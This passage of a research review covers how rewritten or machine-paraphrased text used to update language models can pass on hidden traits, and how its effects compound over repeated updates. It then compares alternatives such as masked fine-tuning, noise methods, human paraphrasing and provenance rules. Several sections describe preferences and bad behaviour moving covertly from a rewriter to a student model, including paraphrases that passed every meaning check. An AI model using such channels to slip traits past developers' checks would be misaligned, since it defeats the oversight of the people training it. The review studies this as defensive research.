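The steering-vector account implies that a trait shouldn't pass easily between unrelated models, because they represent concepts differently. Blank and colleagues tested this with number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two models from different organizations. Neither model's numbers gave the other a clear preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Even Qwen models of other sizes barely picked up the 7-billion-weight model's preference for cats. Their preference changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points, compared with +65.7 points when the student and teacher were the same model.

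Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transmission between different models, using smaller models and many more runs. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The second column below shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. The third shows the median gain among those students only, so the typical gain across all runs was lower.

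| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

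All of these results were well above chance. Shared starting weights therefore help in Pythia but aren't required. In a similar comparison of OLMo models, they made little difference. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 2.1 points when the models had the same starting weights but different pretraining text, and 2.5 points when both differed.

The strongest transmission between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. A developer would normally stop before that. Transmission was also sometimes much stronger in one direction than the other, so a test with one model as teacher is weak evidence of what happens when the roles are reversed.

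The researchers then replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher put each number first. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In text, the closest equivalent would be how often a rewriter uses particular words, which a different model could also learn. It is unknown whether word frequencies explain the dolphin result.

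Some evidence suggests that traits can pass between model families through natural language. Gisler and colleagues describe work by Draganov and colleagues in which answers to ordinary questions passed on preferences between different base models. But the answers still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so the student model may have learned from their content. Gisler and colleagues didn't test whether their more strictly filtered paraphrases would have the same effect on a different model.

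### Choosing a rewriter

The choice of rewriter affects which traits an update could pass on. A developer can use the model being updated, a related version of it, or an unrelated model.

If the model being updated paraphrases the sources without a persona in its prompt, it has no outside trait to introduce. Its existing outlook could still affect the wording, which might weaken any change in attitudes the human sources would cause. There is little evidence about this. The neutral rewriter's paraphrases of insults didn't make students like dolphins less, but Gisler and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on a model's preferences.

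The rewriter's instructions matter even when the rewriter and the updated model are identical. Gisler and colleagues' rewriter with a preference for dolphins had the same weights as its student, as did the model that Blank and colleagues steered toward pirate talk. A prompt asking for enthusiastic study notes could also make the updated model more enthusiastic in general, although nobody has tested the prompts that developers use for knowledge updates.

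For hidden traits, the riskiest rewriter is probably a related version of the model being updated. For example, a developer might update a base model from before chatbots with paraphrases from a chat assistant that was fine-tuned from that model. The assistant has values that the base model lacks, but the two represent concepts in similar ways. Under these conditions, the cat preference that Blank and colleagues trained into a teacher passed to the student, as did the bad behavior in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments fine-tuned models on numbers, though, so they are moderate evidence for the general risk and weak evidence for paraphrases in continued pretraining. A related model of a different size seems less risky, since the effects between Qwen and Pythia models of different sizes were small.

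A rewriter unrelated to the updated model seems least likely to pass on a trait through faithful wording, since transmission between model families was absent or small when students trained on numbers. But any model can learn a claim that the rewriter added or a forecast that it turned into a fact, and an unrelated rewriter may add claims and attitudes that the updated model never had. A developer can at least look for these changes by comparing the rewrites with the human sources, whereas Gisler and colleagues' dolphin paraphrases passed every such check.

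## What happens when rewritten updates are repeated

Developers would update a model many times, so an influence too weak to notice in one update could matter after ten. If a developer feeds earlier rewrites back into the rewriter, the text moves further from the human original with each round. Starting every update from new human articles avoids that, but training on earlier rewritten updates may have changed the rewriter itself.

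### Rewriting text that was already rewritten

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model's output becomes its next input. In one experiment, the researchers had models rephrase 30 short BBC news articles 100 times in a row, instructing them to preserve all the meaning. They compared the wording of each version with the original and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check how many of the version's claims the original supported.

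The wording diverged quickly, while the factual score fell more steadily, with no clear sign of leveling off by the hundredth round. The score probably understates the damage because it covers only the claims a version contains, not those it leaves out. Mixing rewriters didn't cancel out their errors. Llama 3.1 8B on its own stayed closest to the originals, a chain that mixed Llama and Mistral did worse, and adding a third model, Gemma, made the loss steeper.

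Mohamed and colleagues measured in more detail how quickly accuracy fell when articles were repeatedly translated out of English and back. News articles lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. One article was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, it was about a bus being fined, and after 100, it was about a small car being compensated after an explosion. When each round passed through four languages, the factual score fell to 0.054 out of 1 after ten rounds.

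A low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words, almost stopped the loss in French after the first two rounds. But it also reduces the variety of wording that rewriting is meant to provide.

These models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, but much stronger ones also accumulate errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited documents and then reversed each edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten edits and ten reversals, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25 percent of the content on average, although each had scored at least 94 percent after the first edit and reversal. Such edits are harder than paraphrasing, so a paraphrase chain might lose less.

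Repeated paraphrasing can also stop producing new wordings. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession and found that the models tended to alternate between two similar versions. In GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of one sentence, the filibuster was "a safeguard" in the seventh version, "a protection" in the eighth, and "a safeguard" again in the ninth.

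The researchers measured this by calculating what fraction of each version's text would have to change to match the version from two rounds earlier, then subtracting the average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.83. The cycle persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or varied the prompt. Prompting for more varied grammar reduced the score only from 0.80 to 0.67.

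This is partly because they generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable, which favors familiar wording. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports more varied results when GPT-4o mini rephrased sentences 500 times with ordinary random sampling. In the last 50 rounds, 66 to 76 percent of the chains still produced at least one new sentence. But a sentence counted as new if a single word differed, so many could be close variants of each other.

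A developer can avoid rewriting earlier rewrites by giving the rewriter the original human-written article every time, as EntiGraph does. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a given claim. After 20 rewrites in a row, the chance that the claim remains is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the rewriter instead makes 20 separate versions of the original, 19 of them will contain the claim on average.

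Returning to the human originals for each update is possible only if the developer keeps them. A developer who saves only last year's synthetic corpus and rewrites it for the next model starts a chain of rewrites, each based on the last. Returning to the originals also doesn't fix a mistake the rewriter makes nearly every time, such as presenting a council's expected savings as certain.

### How far a model could fall behind

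Even if each update starts from new human-written articles, the model that rewrites them still has its own outlook. If that model is also the one being updated, its outlook partly reflects its earlier rewriting. Even faithful paraphrases can pass on a trait in a single round.

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how this could add up. Represent views on some issue, such as whether towns should close libraries to save money, as positions on a line. Let h(t) be the average position of human text at update t and v(t) the language model's position after that update. Let a be the rewriter's share of influence on the result, from 0 (none) to just under 1. If the language model rewrites the articles for its own next update, then

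v(t+1) = (1 − a)h(t+1) + a·v(t)

Now suppose human views move one unit between updates. A model that was L(t) units behind after the last update is L(t) + 1 behind when the new articles arrive. The update closes all of that gap except the share a:

L(t+1) = a(L(t) + 1)

The lag L settles at a/(1 − a). This leaves the model a quarter of an update behind at a = 0.2, one update behind at a = 0.5, and nine updates behind at a = 0.9.

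The lag has a limit because each update dilutes the influence of earlier ones. Human text from k updates ago has a weight of (1 − a)aᵏ. At a = 0.5, the newest text determines half of the model's position and the previous update's text a quarter. If people's views stopped changing, the model would gradually catch up.

A fixed outside rewriter behaves differently. If its position is always r, the equation becomes

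v(t+1) = (1 − a)h(t+1) + a·r

and the model ends up a(r − h) away from current human text. This displacement grows for as long as human views move away from r. The table compares the two cases when the human text, the model and the rewriter all start at the same position and human views then move one unit per update:

| Updates | Model rewrites for itself, a = 0.2 | Fixed rewriter, a = 0.2 | Model rewrites for itself, a = 0.5 | Fixed rewriter, a = 0.5 |
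|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 behind | 0.20 behind | 0.50 behind | 0.50 behind |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

A rewriter trained only on text from before chatbots would continue to reflect the views in that text even as human views changed, and it would pull each new model back toward those older views. Replacing the rewriter regularly would help only if each replacement reflected current human views.

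Self-rewriting looks better here partly because the equation assumes a model writes exactly in line with its own position. But rewriting may add a slant, such as by making arguments sound more neutral. If this slant shifts the rewriter's position by b each time, one update moves the model by ab, but repeated updates eventually move it by ab/(1 − a). At a = 0.5, that is twice as far as one update moves it.

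Nobody appears to have measured a. It differs from the machine-written share of the training text, which developers can count. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models a similar loop using a countable share, the fraction of a body of text that newly generated text replaces in each round. A rewriter could write 99.7 percent of an update and have almost no influence on its values, if its versions kept the sources' attitudes and its wording carried no traits of its own. The value of a could also differ between subjects, and might be close to zero for the date of the library vote but much higher for whether the closure was regrettable.

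The equations also don't account for the possibility that a small update won't change a model's outlook much, even if people wrote all of it. A model could therefore lag without any rewriting. The equations treat human views as independent of the model, but under the Lock-in Hypothesis, people's views also move toward the model's. That would make the measured lag look smaller than it should.

### Evidence from repeated training

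In the closest experiments, models write new text instead of rewriting human articles. For *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues trained 20 generations of small models on social media posts or Wikipedia paragraphs. Each generation's output went into a shared pool along with new human text, and the next generation trained on a sample from the pool.

On one set of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of each addition was machine-written. They fell further as that share rose to about half, then leveled off. Other datasets were less sensitive. Updates in synthetic continued pretraining are usually much more than half machine-written, but their text stays based on human sources, so quality and diversity may fall less.

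Kovač and colleagues also tracked political lean, using tweets by US senators mixed in five proportions from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. Over the generations, neutral tweets tended to replace extreme ones on both sides. The average lean of the generated tweets moved in different directions depending on the human tweets:

- Strongly left-wing or right-wing tweets led to a weaker lean in the same direction.
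- Moderately left-wing tweets led to a stronger left-wing lean.
- Moderately right-wing tweets led to a left-wing lean.

The equation for a fixed rewriter would produce all three results if r were somewhat left of neutral, and would also explain why the shift was larger when the human tweets were more extreme. Kovač and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but it fits their method, because every generation started from one of the same four base models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pull in grammar and word use. Over ten generations, five separate runs converged on nearly the same profile, which the paper interprets as the model's built-in preference.

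The political result shows that a model's values can shift even when every round includes new human text. It is weak evidence of how large the shift would be in a real update, because the models had only 1 to 2 billion weights and another model classified the tweets' political lean.

A bias can also grow from round to round. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned models on a mixture of real data and text the models had written. Bias in the models' hiring recommendations increased and eventually affected majority groups as well. But the researchers had designed the prompts to produce biased text, which corresponds to a large b in the equations above, and a developer's rewriter would have no such instruction.

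Most research on repeated training concerns model collapse, in which models lose the variety of the original data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a very small model on the previous one's output. The models increasingly wrote text that had been probable from the start, and rare material tended to disappear. Keeping 10 percent of the original human text in each round left only minor damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse doesn't occur if synthetic data is added to the human data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that some harm remains unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, but it compares mixed data with purely human data and doesn't test whether the harm keeps growing. A model that avoids collapse can still shift in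 values. If half the articles about the library support the closure and half oppose it, an updated model could express both views in varied language but favor closure 60 percent of the time. Keeping human text from earlier years helps preserve variety, but it also gives older attitudes more weight, so it could increase the lag.

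## Getting variety without machine-written text

A developer who does without a rewriter to avoid its influence needs another source of variety. A program can alter the human text mechanically, or more people can write about the same facts. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval.

### Restoring hidden words

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, took their idea from masked diffusion models, a newer type of language model. Instead of writing from left to right, a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each blank. To train one, a developer hides a random share t of the tokens in a text and scores the model's predictions of the hidden ones:

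loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

The sum covers only the hidden tokens. Dividing by t compensates for having fewer predictions to score when few tokens are hidden. Both t and the choice of hidden tokens change on every pass, so a single text provides many different prediction tasks.

Masked fine-tuning gives an ordinary model similar practice. A program hides between 5 and 95 percent of the tokens in a text, and the model, instructed to restore the text, learns to write out the whole original. The table shows three ways to hide words in a sentence about the library, treating each word as one token. The correct output is always "The council voted 5–4 to close the library."

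| What the model receives | What it has to work out | A question this prepares it for |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5–4 to ___ the ___ | The closure of the library, from the council and the vote | What did the council vote to do? |
| ___ ___ voted ___ to close the library | The council and the margin, from the closure | Who voted to close the library? |
| The council voted ___ to close the library | The margin, from everything else | How close was the vote? |

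The second exercise is the important one because the model has to produce "council" when "library" is already in its input. That never happens in ordinary training on this sentence, since "council" comes first. There are 255 ways to hide at least one of the eight words, though some hide too many clues to be useful.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on 100 invented biographies, 94 Wikipedia passages about events in 2025, and the invented names and descriptions from the reversal-curse experiments. Forward questions followed the order of the text. Backward questions reversed it, for example by listing three details from a biography and asking for the person's name. The score was the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B and for LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size:

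| Model and training | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama, ordinary training on originals | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama, ordinary training with paraphrases | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning on originals | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
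| Llama, masked fine-tuning with paraphrases | 96.5% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 79.4% |
| LLaDA, originals | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| LLaDA, with paraphrases | 99.1% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

These paraphrases kept the information in its original order, so they did little for backward questions. Ordinary training on a second set of paraphrases of the Wikipedia passages, which also changed the order, reached 72.1 percent on forward questions and 62.8 percent on backward ones. Masked fine-tuning on the unchanged passages did much better than training on either set of paraphrases. Three other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results on the Wikipedia passages.

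The table shows each method at the point in training where it scored best. This favors ordinary training on the originals, which improved briefly and then got worse as the model overfitted. Pan and colleagues fitted a curve to that method's forward scores on the Wikipedia passages, and it levels off at about 24 percent.

Oddly, adding paraphrases made masked fine-tuning worse on the Wikipedia passages for all four ordinary models. The test may be responsible. The model that wrote the questions was instructed to use the passage's exact words, and the scoring rewarded exact words in the answers, so training on the original wording had an advantage. The scores may therefore overstate how well a model would answer someone who asks about the library in their own words. Paraphrases still helped in some cases. When an invented fact put the name first, they raised Llama 8B's score on forward questions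 after masked fine-tuning from 65.8 to 96.9 percent.

The experiments were also small. The Wikipedia passages had 110 to 125 tokens each, or about 11,000 in total, while the documents used to test EntiGraph had 1.3 million. The answers to the questions about the Wikipedia passages were names, places and dates of at most five words, so the questions didn't test whether a model can apply a new fact, as the question about the Zorvathine vessel does.

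Two further tests suggest that the benefit comes from restoring the text. When Pan and colleagues replaced the partly hidden copy with random tokens, the model did no better than with ordinary training. When they hid nothing, the method failed completely, because the model could copy the answer from its input.

Allen-Zhu and Li had found that training a different type of model to restore hidden words usually didn't work. Pan and colleagues point out that such models normally train with a fixed share of words hidden, often 15 percent, whereas diffusion models train with a varying share. That may explain the difference in results, although a fixed share of 50 or 75 percent also worked well when Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already capable.

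Masked fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation in each training step, since every text appears once with gaps and once in full, but it doesn't require a rewriter. A random number generator chooses the gaps, and every word the model learns to write comes from a person. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, another model wrote the test questions and the paraphrases used for comparison, but the masked training on the originals used none of its text. For an update that requires human wording, this is the most promising of the mechanical methods.

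### Why hiding words helps with reversed questions

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that masked fine-tuning was less reliable. They trained models on many facts in both directions, to show the models that the relations could be reversed, and then tested them on facts that had appeared in only one direction. A small model trained from scratch on very regular artificial facts answered 99.5 percent of reversed questions correctly. Google's Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0 percent correctly on invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons of nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Models given ordinary training scored close to zero on all three tests.

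The celebrities came from the same source as the names and descriptions Pan and colleagues used. In their tests, masked fine-tuning without paraphrases scored about 90 percent or more on backward questions. Scoring may explain part of the gap, since Coda-Forno and colleagues required the correct name and Pan and colleagues gave partial credit. The two teams also used different models, so it is hard to say which figure a developer should expect.

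Coda-Forno and colleagues then changed the training so that the gaps never fell on the entity that came first in the fact. In the library sentence, this would mean never hiding "the council", so the model could always copy those words and would get no practice at working them out from the closure. Accuracy on reversed questions dropped to zero in all three sets.

They also looked for signs that the model had combined the two directions into one piece of knowledge. If it had, its activations when recalling a fact forward and backward should have been similar, but they were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The model seems to have stored "the council closed the library" and "the library was closed by the council" as two separate memories. But the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear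 link may exist.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, offer an explanation for diffusion models. They analyze a model with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the prediction at another position. Suppose the model has to recover a hidden token A and can see a token B. B adds this amount to the score for A:

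α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is how strongly the model's weights connect B to A, regardless of where the two tokens are. The attention weight α depends on position. Training on "[hidden] is B" increases Y(A, B). The reversed question "B is [hidden]" uses the same Y(A, B), so the training helps there too, provided that the attention weight on B is still large enough in its new position.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The diffusion models recovered the right letter 97 to 99 percent of the time in the trained order and 34 to 56 percent of the time in reverse. Ordinary one-layer models did at least as well in the trained order but scored zero in reverse. When the researchers changed how the model represents position so that reversal had less effect on attention, the reverse score rose to more than 99 percent, as the theory predicts.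 Training LLaDA on facts about parents and children in one order also made the correct answers to reversed questions more probable, though still less probable than in the trained order.

This fits the finding about separate memories. Y(A, B), which connects the library to the council, is a different quantity from Y(B, A), which connects the council to the library. Hiding the council strengthens the first and hiding the library strengthens the second, so a model needs practice with both. But the theory covers only one-layer diffusion models, not masked fine-tuning of ordinary models, and one of its steps relies on a statistical assumption that Jeon and colleagues say nobody has established for practical models.

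If a model learns only the connections it practises, hiding words should work well for anything an article states directly, because random gaps eventually cover every detail. It probably helps less with conclusions readers have to draw. EntiGraph would write out the connection between the council and the town's public computers, but if the article only implies it, the model has no such sentence to restore.

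### Damaging or reordering the text

*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that keeps ordinary next-word prediction. A program replaces some of the tokens the model reads, but not the tokens the model has to predict. For example, the model might read "The council window 5–4 to close the" and still have to predict "library". On the next pass, the program replaces different tokens.

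This makes it harder for a model to rely on the exact combination of earlier details, the shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li found, because some of those details are missing or wrong on each pass. Pan and colleagues' random tokens didn't help, perhaps because they came before the text and left its words intact.

On a set of documents about 24 invented companies, Mistral 7B gave these results:

| Training text | Accuracy |
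|---|---|
| Originals | 13.6% |
| Originals with random replacement words | 26.4% |
| Originals with hidden words | 27.6% |
| Tenfold paraphrasing | 27.4% |
| Tenfold EntiGraph text | 36.1% |
| Damaged text with tenfold paraphrasing | 43.4% |
| Damaged text with tenfold EntiGraph text | 53.1% |

Hiding words in the originals matched tenfold paraphrasing with about 15 percent of the computation. But it fell well short of EntiGraph, and combining the two worked far better than either alone. Pulivarthi and colleagues conclude that damaging the text reduces the need for paraphrases but does not fully replace them.

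The improvement also depended heavily on the model. Across four sets of documents, hiding words raised Mistral's average accuracy from 17.6 to 25.9 percent, but raised Qwen3-14B's only from 17.8 to 19.9 percent and Llama 2's from 13.9 to 14.8 percent. The method probably does little for reversed questions, because the model still predicts each word only from the words before it.

Most versions of KItCAT use no other model. One hides important words, which it finds by counting how often words occur. Another uses a small language model to choose plausible replacements, so the model being updated might read "open the library" instead of "close the library". The updated model never learns to write the replacement, but a developer who wants no influence from other models can easily avoid this version, and random replacements did better on average anyway.

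Reordering the human text also needs no model. Allen-Zhu and Li showed how much this can help by shuffling biographies in which each sentence stands on its own. News articles are harder to shuffle, because a sentence that begins "She also said" makes little sense without the one before it. Pan and colleagues tried reversing the text while keeping names intact, a method from Golovneva and colleagues. With it, Llama 8B scored 60.9 percent on forward questions about the Wikipedia passages and 42.5 percent on backward ones. These scores were better than those from training on the originals alone but far below those from masked fine-tuning.

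Liu's experiment on news articles showed that order can also slant a text. A random shuffle loses the reporter's emphasis but doesn't consistently replace it with a rewriter's.

### Noise inside the model

An older method varies the model's activations and leaves the text alone. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, called it LaPael. As the model reads a sentence during training, a small added network slightly changes the activations in its early layers, so the later layers process a different version each time. If h is the list of activations for a token, the network replaces it with

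h × [(1 − m) + m × z]

where z is a list of random multipliers and m is a number between 0 and 1. At m = 0 nothing changes. The network learns to choose m for each token, because too much noise on a key name could destroy the meaning.

LaPael still needs paraphrases to learn what kind of noise to add. Kang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase a separate set of sentences, then trained the network so that its noise affected later activations in about the same way as the paraphrases did. The trained network worked on new documents and other subjects without further paraphrasing.

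None of the rewriter's words enter the training text about the new facts, but its paraphrases still have some influence on the update because they determine which changes to the activations count as harmless. Blank and colleagues' work on steering vectors suggests that changes to activations can carry a preference, so a rewriter's preference might reach the model this way too, but Kang and colleagues didn't test for this.

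Having people rather than a machine write LaPael's paraphrases would take fairly little work. The method improved on ordinary training even when its network had learned from paraphrases of only 50 sentences. At ten paraphrases each, people would write 500 sentences once, and the developer could then use the same network for many updates.

Kang and colleagues first tested LaPael on short statements that GPT-4 Turbo had written from questions and answers, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller." On statements based on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, 66.3 percent of the model's answers exactly matched the correct answer after ordinary training, 68.5 percent after training with paraphrases and 72.5 percent with LaPael. LaPael also beat paraphrasing on a second set and did about as well on a third.

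LaPael's results on real documents were much weaker. On Wikipedia articles about events in the United States in mid-2024, it raised exact matches from 11.0 to 15.3 percent. NEFTune, an earlier method that adds random noise and needs no paraphrases, reached 15.4 percent. LaPael did better on a measure that gives partial credit, but a developer who wants to avoid a rewriter could get much of the benefit from random noise. Kang and colleagues say LaPael is still less effective than retrieval.

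### Several human accounts

People can also supply the variety. When several reporters cover the same event, each chooses which facts to include, what order to put them in and how to explain them, so their reports differ more than twenty paraphrases of one article would. The reporters' own attitudes also show in their writing, and an update meant to follow changes in human opinion should preserve them. Lee and colleagues found early signs that human-written explanations help in the same way as machine-written ones.

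But many events get only one report, and outlets often reprint the same agency story. Even when there are several reports, some may be machine-written. The Pew Research Center found signs of substantial AI writing in 35 percent of a sample of English-language webpages published since ChatGPT's launch, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. If the share were the same for news reports, there would be only about a 12 percent chance that five independent reports of an event were all free of such writing. The share for established news outlets could be quite different, but a developer would still have to check each report.

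A developer could instead pay people to write paraphrases. Suppose that a token is about three-quarters of a word and that a person who reads a passage and carefully rewords it produces 600 words an hour. The 1.3 million tokens used to test EntiGraph are about 975,000 words, so rewording them 24 times would produce 23.4 million words and take 39,000 hours. That is nearly 22 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. At $20 an hour, it would cost $780,000, not including the cost of checking the results.

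Halving the speed would double the cost to $780,000, which a large AI company could afford. Matching EntiGraph's 455 million tokens would be much harder, taking about 316 person-years at the original speed. Smaller updates are manageable. Rewording a 300-word report on the library vote 24 times would take about 12 hours, and writing 24 examples of a single fact, at 25 words each, would take about one hour. A developer could reserve this work for important facts that have only one human source.

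The harder problem is making sure that people do the writing, because rewording someone else's text is tedious and a chatbot can do it in seconds. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) measured how often paid online workers used models to summarize scientific abstracts, a similar task chosen partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a model.

The newest evidence is a survey of 155 researchers that Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues ran between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had paid online workers for free-text answers, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60 percent. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey itself.

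This shows how many researchers noticed the problem, so a developer can't use it to estimate what share of commissioned paraphrases would be machine-written. Some researchers surely missed cases, and others may have mistaken human writing for a model's, since the most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 30 to 40 percent of online workers used models to produce text. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 percent of participants from a popular research platform said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions.

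These findings concern people who use a chatbot to write. Programs that complete surveys on their own seem to be a smaller problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of them on most platforms, although chatbots appeared to have completed 16 percent of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Warnings and technical barriers have limited effect. Of the researchers who had seen model-written answers and taken precautions, about two-thirds had warned workers against using models and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a stricter check, which compares the number of keystrokes with the length of the answer. This would catch pasted text but not someone who retypes a chatbot's paraphrase. Even honest writers may have picked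 up some of a chatbot's wording, as Rahman and colleagues' participants did.

A developer would probably do better to employ a few known writers to work on computers without access to a model. This would cost more per hour and make it harder to hire many people at once. It would also reduce variety, because 24 versions by one tired person may resemble one another almost as much as a model's paraphrases do.

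### Leaving the weights alone

With retrieval, a developer doesn't need multiple wordings, and the language model reads the reporter's own text. A search model may affect which articles the language model sees, but it doesn't change their text.

Retrieval has practical drawbacks. Pan and colleagues note that long inputs take a lot of computation to process and that models make worse use of inputs as they get longer. They also point out that some knowledge, such as how to win at chess, is hard to put into words.

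A similar problem arises with values. Suppose people have become much more opposed to closing libraries since the model's training cutoff. If someone asks whether towns should close libraries, a search system can find recent human-written articles and the model can report the opinions in them. But someone who asks for help cutting a town's budget may never mention libraries, so nothing in the request would prompt the system to look for recent opinions about them. Whether the model suggests closing the library first or only as a last resort would then depend on attitudes already in its weights. The same is true of what the model treats as controversial, which objections it raises without being asked, and how much it defers to the user.

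Text in a model's input can change its behavior as well as supply information. A short system prompt was enough to make GPT-4.1 nano favor dolphins. A developer could therefore put a description of current human attitudes into every conversation. But someone would have to condense the views of millions of people into a few pages, and if a model did it, the description would reflect that model's choices. The description would also cover only the subjects its writer had thought of, and its effect would end as soon as the developer removed it.

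A developer who only needs to add new facts can therefore probably rely on retrieval. Keeping the model's general attitudes in step with people's requires changing the weights, and masked fine-tuning could do that using only words that people wrote. It is unclear how well this would work, because the experiments on hidden words, damaged text and noise tested only whether models could answer questions. ProgressGym's historical models also suggest that even a large amount of purely human text may change a model's outlook only a little.

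## Which rewritten text a provenance rule could admit, and how to test it

Masked fine-tuning and human paraphrases can supply variety without a rewriter. But damaging the source text, as masking does, worked best when combined with machine-written text, and human paraphrases are expensive. A developer may therefore want a rule that accepts some machine wording but not the rewriter's influence.

### Three possible rules

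A human-words rule would exclude all machine-written words. A same-meaning rule would accept machine wording that keeps the meaning of the human source. A measured-influence rule would accept any wording from a rewriter, as long as training on its text had no measurable effect on the updated model's values.

The table applies these rules to the article about the library, which houses the town's only public computers:

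| Training text | Human-words rule | Same-meaning rule | Measured-influence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter's sentences with some words hidden | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A model's faithful paraphrase | Reject | Accept | Accept if the rewriter passes |
| A model's deduction: "Unless the town gets public computers somewhere else, it will have none" | Reject | Depends on whether deductions count | Accept if the rewriter passes |
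| A model's guess: "The council closed the library to save money" | Reject | Reject | Accept if the rewriter passes |

The human-words rule is the easiest to state but takes the most work to follow, since people have to write every extra version. It also misses a model's influence when that influence doesn't come through the words. A person may have picked up an argument from a chatbot, or a model may have chosen which human texts to use. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) took its source text from web pages that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on a classifier that relies on Llama 3 70B's judgments of educational value. If such a classifier gave slightly higher scores to articles in favor of closing libraries, an update could favor closing them even though people had written every word of it. A developer who adopts this rule should therefore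 also avoid using models to select texts.

The same-meaning rule is a minor limitation for short news reports, where plain rephrasing already works well. It is a bigger limitation for long documents, because a strict version would exclude the explanations and connections that make EntiGraph and Active Reading effective.

Its main weakness is that the meaning of each paraphrase has to be checked, and when there are thousands, another model will usually do the checking. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives a typical procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol paraphrased questions that had fixed answer options. Qwen3-8B then embedded each question and its paraphrase, discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.80, and checked whether the original answers still fitted. For four questions, fewer than five paraphrases passed, so the researchers wrote the rest themselves. This procedure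 is reasonable for short questions, but in news reports a similarity score can miss small changes in meaning. Even a perfect check of meaning would have accepted the paraphrases that transmitted a liking for dolphins.

The measured-influence rule addresses the developer's actual concern and could allow the most effective rewriting methods. But it requires training several models to test a rewriter, and the test can miss problems that the developer's questions don't cover. For example, a rewriter could pass a test about values and still fill the update with false claims about why councils close libraries.

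The same-meaning and measured-influence rules each catch some problems the other misses. A developer could check every rewrite against its source, which would catch most false claims, and test each rewriter's influence once before using it, which might catch traits that the wording carries even when the meaning is unchanged.

### Where existing rules draw the line

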